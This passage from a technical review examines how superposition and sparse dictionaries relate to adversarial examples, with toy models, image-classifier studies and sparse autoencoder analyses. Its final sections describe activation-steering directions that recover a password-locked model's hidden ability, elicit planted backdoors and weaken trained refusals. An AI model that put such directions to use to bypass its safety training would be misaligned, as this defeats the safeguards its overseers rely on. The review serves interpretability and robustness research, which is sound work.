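The three atoms of the running example, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, can serve as the directions for three classes, used both to store the evidence and to read it. An input with evidence $(1, 0, 0.7)$ gets scores of 1.42, 0.56 and 1.30, so the network correctly picks the first class. The most efficient direction towards the third class is $(-0.4, 0.8, 0.4)$. Its largest entry belongs to the second class, which is neither the current answer nor the target. A step of length 0.12 changes the evidence to $(0.95, 0.10, 0.75)$, where the first and third scores are tied at 1.40. A slightly longer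 step makes the network pick the third class, even though the first still has clearly the most evidence. The evidence for the third class doesn't catch up with the first until the step length reaches about 0.37.

If the directions were perpendicular, which would require a third dimension, the shortest step that changes the network's answer would be 0.21 long. At that point the evidence for the two classes is equal, so the network changes its answer only when the right answer changes.

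The example also shows why interference is hard to distinguish from predictive patterns. A sixth of the perturbation's squared length adds real evidence for the third class, and another sixth removes evidence for the first. A new network trained on such perturbations, relabelled as in the 2019 experiment, would learn something true about the third class and something false about the second. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) similarly attribute the relabelling result to perturbations that encode interfering combinations of useful circuits.

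### Changing the amount of superposition

In their toy models, Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to adversarial examples rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Interference between features may explain this. If $n$ unit vectors are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the squared inner products of one vector with all of them, itself included, add up to $n/m$. For the pentagon of five features in a plane, the sum is 2.5. If we ignore thresholds, a perturbation of a given length can therefore change one feature's reading by up to $\sqrt{2.5} \approx 1.6$ times as much as it could without interference, and the squared error is up to 2.5 times as large.

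Elhage's team hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial vulnerability in real networks, because other theories also explain adversarial examples well. Gorton and Lewis seriously consider that superposition may be the main cause. They trained 30 toy models to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, varying how often the features were present. Vulnerability generally increased with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

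They also ran the experiment in reverse and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In the pair of models they examined most closely, the ordinary model had about twice as much overlap between features as the robust one. The robust models tended to be harder to attack than their number of features per dimension would predict, so the arrangement of the directions must matter as well as their number.

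Stevinson and colleagues separately varied the number of classes and the width of the compressed layer. The table shows their networks' accuracy under attack.

| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

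When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial example in which the true class stayed the same. This is good evidence that superposition alone can make a network vulnerable.

The team also reports that PGD perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the direction given by the formula. This is weaker evidence for superposition than it may seem. In a linear network, the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, so a competent gradient attack will follow it whether or not the features overlap.

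Interference can also explain why attacks transfer between networks, if the networks arrange their features alike. Rotating all of a network's feature directions together doesn't change their inner products, so it doesn't change the best perturbations either. Networks trained from different random seeds arranged the classes differently when the evidence for different classes was independent in the training data, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When neighbouring classes tended to occur together, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% of attacks transferred. On this account, the data influence transfer by determining which features can overlap with little harm to performance.

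### Interference in image classifiers

Nobody can set the amount of superposition in a large classifier, so the evidence there is less direct. Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet at several strengths. With the same number of active atoms, SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other hypothesis to explain it.

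The SAE result also fits an alternative explanation based on the 2019 theory. If adversarial training makes a network ignore non-robust features, the network has fewer features to represent, so its activations become easier to reconstruct even if the remaining features overlap as much as before.

Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on four image data sets and inserted a narrow linear layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they compared, across classes, how strongly the pixel perturbation pushed each class's score and how much that class's direction overlapped with the difference between the target and source directions. They excluded the source and target classes because these two measures would automatically agree for them. The table shows results for CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel.

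| Width of the inserted layer | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between class directions | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Correlation between the two lists | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy without attack | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy under attack | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

Some of the high correlation at small widths follows from linear algebra. The class scores are a linear function of the narrow layer, so when that layer has two dimensions, two numbers determine all ten score changes. Both lists must then come from the same two-dimensional family, and a successful attack has to push roughly from source to target. The correlation of 0.61 for CIFAR-100 is more informative, because a layer with 20 dimensions lets the lists differ much more.

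The last row of the table weakens the claim that overlap between class directions causes the vulnerability. Widening the layer from 2 to 10 dimensions cuts the average overlap by about four fifths, but accuracy under attack hardly changes. By contrast, giving every class its own dimension in the toy task removed adversarial examples altogether. Stevinson's team uses the same figures to argue that attacks do not succeed merely because a narrow layer reduces the network's capacity, since accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose with width. This seems sound, but it doesn't explain why the widest network is still vulnerable. Interference between unlabelled features in earlier layers might explain it, but measuring that would require a dictionary for each layer.

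The team describes superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and expects other mechanisms to dominate in some networks. The vision transformer results support the cautious version of this claim, since overlap between classes influences which scores other than the target's an attack disturbs, at least in narrow layers, but does not determine whether the attack succeeds.

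### The dictionary of the images

Weitzner and Giryes (2023), in *On The Relationship Between Universal Adversarial Attacks And Sparse Representations*, look for the source of adversarial vulnerability in the data. Natural images have approximately sparse codes under a suitable dictionary, and every classifier of photographs works with such images. If some small changes to an image greatly alter its code, the same changes could cause different networks to misclassify many images, which would explain both universal perturbations and transfer between networks.

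A change can alter the code more when the atoms involved are poorly conditioned, meaning close to linearly dependent. For the pair $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, the singular values are 1.26 and 0.63. A change of length 0.1 along the weak direction, $(0.45, -0.89)$, moves the exact code by $0.1/0.63 \approx 0.16$. A change of the same length along the strong direction, $(0.89, 0.45)$, moves it by only 0.08. If the two atoms were almost parallel, with an inner product of 0.99, the smaller singular value would be 0.1, and a change of length 0.1 could move the code by a full unit.

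Weitzner and Giryes began with artificial data, in which each vector had 250 entries and combined 50 atoms from a random dictionary of 500. They trained LISTA to compute the codes, attacked it with PGD, and gave the perturbed vectors to two solvers that contain no neural network, L1 minimisation and orthogonal matching pursuit. The perturbations disturbed the codes from L1 minimisation more than random noise of the same length did, and the same was true for matching pursuit when it stopped at a set reconstruction error. When matching pursuit could use only 50 atoms, the correct number, the attack disturbed the codes no more than noise did. Many of the errors in the other settings were extra atoms, which this limit excludes.

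Weitzner and Giryes trained a WideResNet-28 to classify CIFAR-10 images and a convolutional version of LISTA to compute sparse codes for the same images. They then attacked only the classifier, using PGD and AutoAttack, and encoded the attacked images. In the example they plot, both attacks changed the sparse code far more than noise of the same size did, especially the coefficients that had been close to zero. The sparse coder played no part in the attack, so the perturbation affects something the two networks have in common. Both networks are convolutional, and the effect of architecture is left to future work.

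Next, the researchers measured how strongly the perturbations for the whole test set aligned with each atom. Compared with noise, the perturbations were more closely aligned with some atoms and closer to perpendicular to others. The researchers then repeatedly drew 30 atoms from the 60 most aligned and computed each group's singular values. These groups were worse conditioned than groups of the least aligned atoms, which were worse conditioned than groups drawn from the whole dictionary. The differences disappeared when they replaced the learned dictionary with a random one. A ResNet-50 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, showed a similar pattern of alignment.

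Weitzner and Giryes interpret this as PGD picking out the worst directions in the data, but I think a simpler explanation is possible. Tsuzuku and Sato found that perturbations of convolutional networks are concentrated at certain spatial frequencies, so the atoms most aligned with them will tend to have those frequencies too. Atoms that resemble one another are poorly conditioned as a group, regardless of the attack. A random dictionary would not reveal this effect, because none of its atoms align strongly with anything. Alignment also differs from sensitivity. In the two-atom example, the vector most aligned with both atoms lies along their strong direction, where the code changes least. A better test would measure how much of each perturbation lies along the group's weak directions.

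### A perturbation built from the data's dictionary

The same paper also works in the other direction, from the dictionary to the attack. The simplest version of their "Dict-Attack" solves

$$\max_{\alpha} \; \|\alpha\|_2 \quad \text{subject to } \|D\alpha\|_2 \le \epsilon ,$$

which looks for the largest code that a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ can have. Its answer is the direction in data space that belongs to the smallest singular value of $D$. (For an overcomplete dictionary this has to be the smallest non-zero one, because some codes cancel out completely.) The result is a single perturbation for all inputs. On the artificial data, it disturbed LISTA and both classical solvers more than PGD did. PGD perturbations also lost about 20% of their effect when moved from one LISTA network to another, but Dict-Attack worked equally well on both.

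To attack image classifiers, Weitzner and Giryes added a linear classifier trained on the sparse codes. The attack maximises $\alpha^\top (w_i - w_c)$ under the same limit on $D\alpha$, where $w_c$ and $w_i$ are the linear classifier's weights for the current class and the nearest wrong class. This gives one perturbation for each ordered pair of classes, so at most 90 for ten classes. The linear classifier's output determines which one to add to a given image.

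These perturbations reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on MNIST and a WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10, although the attack had used neither network. They reduced accuracy more than random noise did, and more than universal perturbations computed from the same linear classifier. Weitzner and Giryes acknowledge that the success rate is below that of the best attacks, and present the method only as evidence of a connection.

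The attack depends on labels as well as on the dictionary. For CIFAR-10, the researchers also adjusted the dictionary while training the linear classifier. Charles and colleagues had already shown that linear classifiers trained on the same data share adversarial directions, so an attack built from a linear classifier should transfer to some extent with any reasonable representation of the images. Repeating the attack with a linear classifier on raw pixels, or on codes from a random dictionary, would show how much the learned atoms contribute.

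In the artificial data, the codes of PGD perturbations had more and larger non-zero coefficients than the codes of random noise. The dictionary that described the data sparsely was therefore a poor dictionary for the perturbations, which matters for anyone who hopes to use a single dictionary for both images and perturbations. Thaker and colleagues relied on a similar difference when they gave images and attacks separate dictionaries.

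### Attacks decomposed by sparse autoencoders

If attacks work through interference, they should weakly activate many features, so more of an SAE's atoms should be active. Gorton and Lewis tested this on ResNet-18 with 100,000 images per condition. The table gives the average number of active atoms.

| Layer | Clean images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
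| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

In the last stage, PGD nearly triples the count, as the interference account predicts, while the one-step attack FGSM leaves it almost unchanged. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an iterative attack can exploit interference that builds up from layer to layer. But their comparison does not include images with random noise of the same size, and an SAE trained on ordinary photographs might activate extra atoms for any unusual activation. If most of the extra atoms related to the target class, the result would instead support the predictive-pattern account.

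Stevinson and colleagues include noisy images in a preliminary study of CLIP, a vision transformer trained to match images with text. They used existing SAEs with 49,152 atoms and 10,000 pairs of clean and attacked images. To check that the SAEs preserve the attack, they first replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions. Accuracy on attacked images rose from zero to only 1–2% at layers 2, 5 and 8. It rose to 11% at layer 11, but reconstructions at that layer also cut accuracy on clean images to 86%. An SAE trained on clean images therefore reproduces most of the perturbation's effect, unlike the patch dictionaries that defenders use as filters. They then plotted how many atoms, and which ones, the clean, attacked and noisy images shared, but they treat those plots as exploratory.

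For language models, *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the SAE features of adversarial strings overlap about four times as much with one another as with those of random text (0.36 versus 0.09). Small changes to the input can disturb the SAE codes themselves, so a changed code does not necessarily mean that the network's own features changed in the same way.

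### Directions chosen for their effect on later layers

ADiL learns pixel directions based on their effect on the output, without reconstructing anything. Mack and Turner's *Deep causal transcoding* applies a similar principle inside a language model. It searches for vectors that, when added to the residual stream at an early layer, strongly change the activations about ten layers later. Each vector is the same for every prompt, so it resembles a universal perturbation applied to activations.

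Let $\Delta(\theta)$ be the change in the later layer when the vector $\theta$ is added to the earlier one, averaged over tokens and a few prompts. The best-performing version of the method, which *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) also uses as a baseline, approximates this change by

$$\hat\Delta(\theta) = \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell \left( e^{\,v_\ell^\top \theta} - 1 \right) u_\ell .$$

Each $v_\ell$ is a direction in the earlier layer, $u_\ell$ is the direction it produces in the later one, and $\alpha_\ell$ is the strength of the link. Both vectors have length one. For steps of length $R$ and fixed strengths, fitting this approximation amounts to maximising

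$$\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, u_\ell^\top \Delta(R v_\ell) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{\ell \ne k} \alpha_\ell \alpha_k\, (u_\ell^\top u_k) \left( e^{\,v_\ell^\top v_k} - 1 \right).$$

The first sum rewards directions with a large effect, and the second penalises pairs that are similar in both input and output. In practice, the algorithm follows only the gradient of the first sum. It makes the directions perpendicular before each update to keep them distinct, but the final directions may still overlap.

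A linear version reduces to the SVD of the Jacobian between the two layers, much like the method in *Art of singular vectors*. It can find no more directions than the layer has dimensions, and it recovers the true ones only if they are perpendicular. SVD had the same limitation with the 45 class pairs of a linear classifier. The exponential form accounts for how the effect changes with larger steps, which helps separate overlapping directions. In tests of whether a direction learned on a few prompts worked on new ones, the exponential form did best and the exact linear version did worst.

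The method does not look for sparse codes or depend on which features are active in the training data. An SAE has no reason to learn a feature that never appears in its data, but a direction can have a large effect even if no recorded activation contains it. Such directions interest attackers, as well as auditors who want to know what a model might do in unfamiliar situations.

Learned directions can bring out behaviour that normally stays hidden. One test used a mathematics model trained to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the best learned direction raised accuracy from 3% to 23%, recovering about a third of the hidden ability. In Mack's earlier *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a vector trained on a single arithmetic prompt raised a small model's accuracy on similar problems from 11% to 63%. Other vectors brought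 out planted backdoor behaviour from one ordinary prompt, although the method failed on subtler backdoors. Random vectors of the same length usually only reworded the answer, so the size of the change to the activations cannot explain these effects.

A direction with a large effect does not necessarily correspond to one feature. *Deep causal transcoding* reports more than 200 linearly independent directions that each weakened one model's trained refusals. The post suggests that many features may correspond to one human concept. Long steps could also account for some of these directions, as they could for ADiL. Repeating the count with shorter steps would help separate these explanations.

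Unlike pixel perturbations, these directions lie in the same space as SAE atoms, so a researcher could fit both to the same layer and check whether each high-impact direction matches a single atom, needs a combination of many, or falls mostly outside what the SAE can reconstruct. A single match would favour the view that attacks act through the network's ordinary features, while a broad combination of overlapping atoms would favour interference. A large unreconstructed part would be harder to interpret, since it could be a feature missing from the SAE's training data or a direction the network never normally uses.
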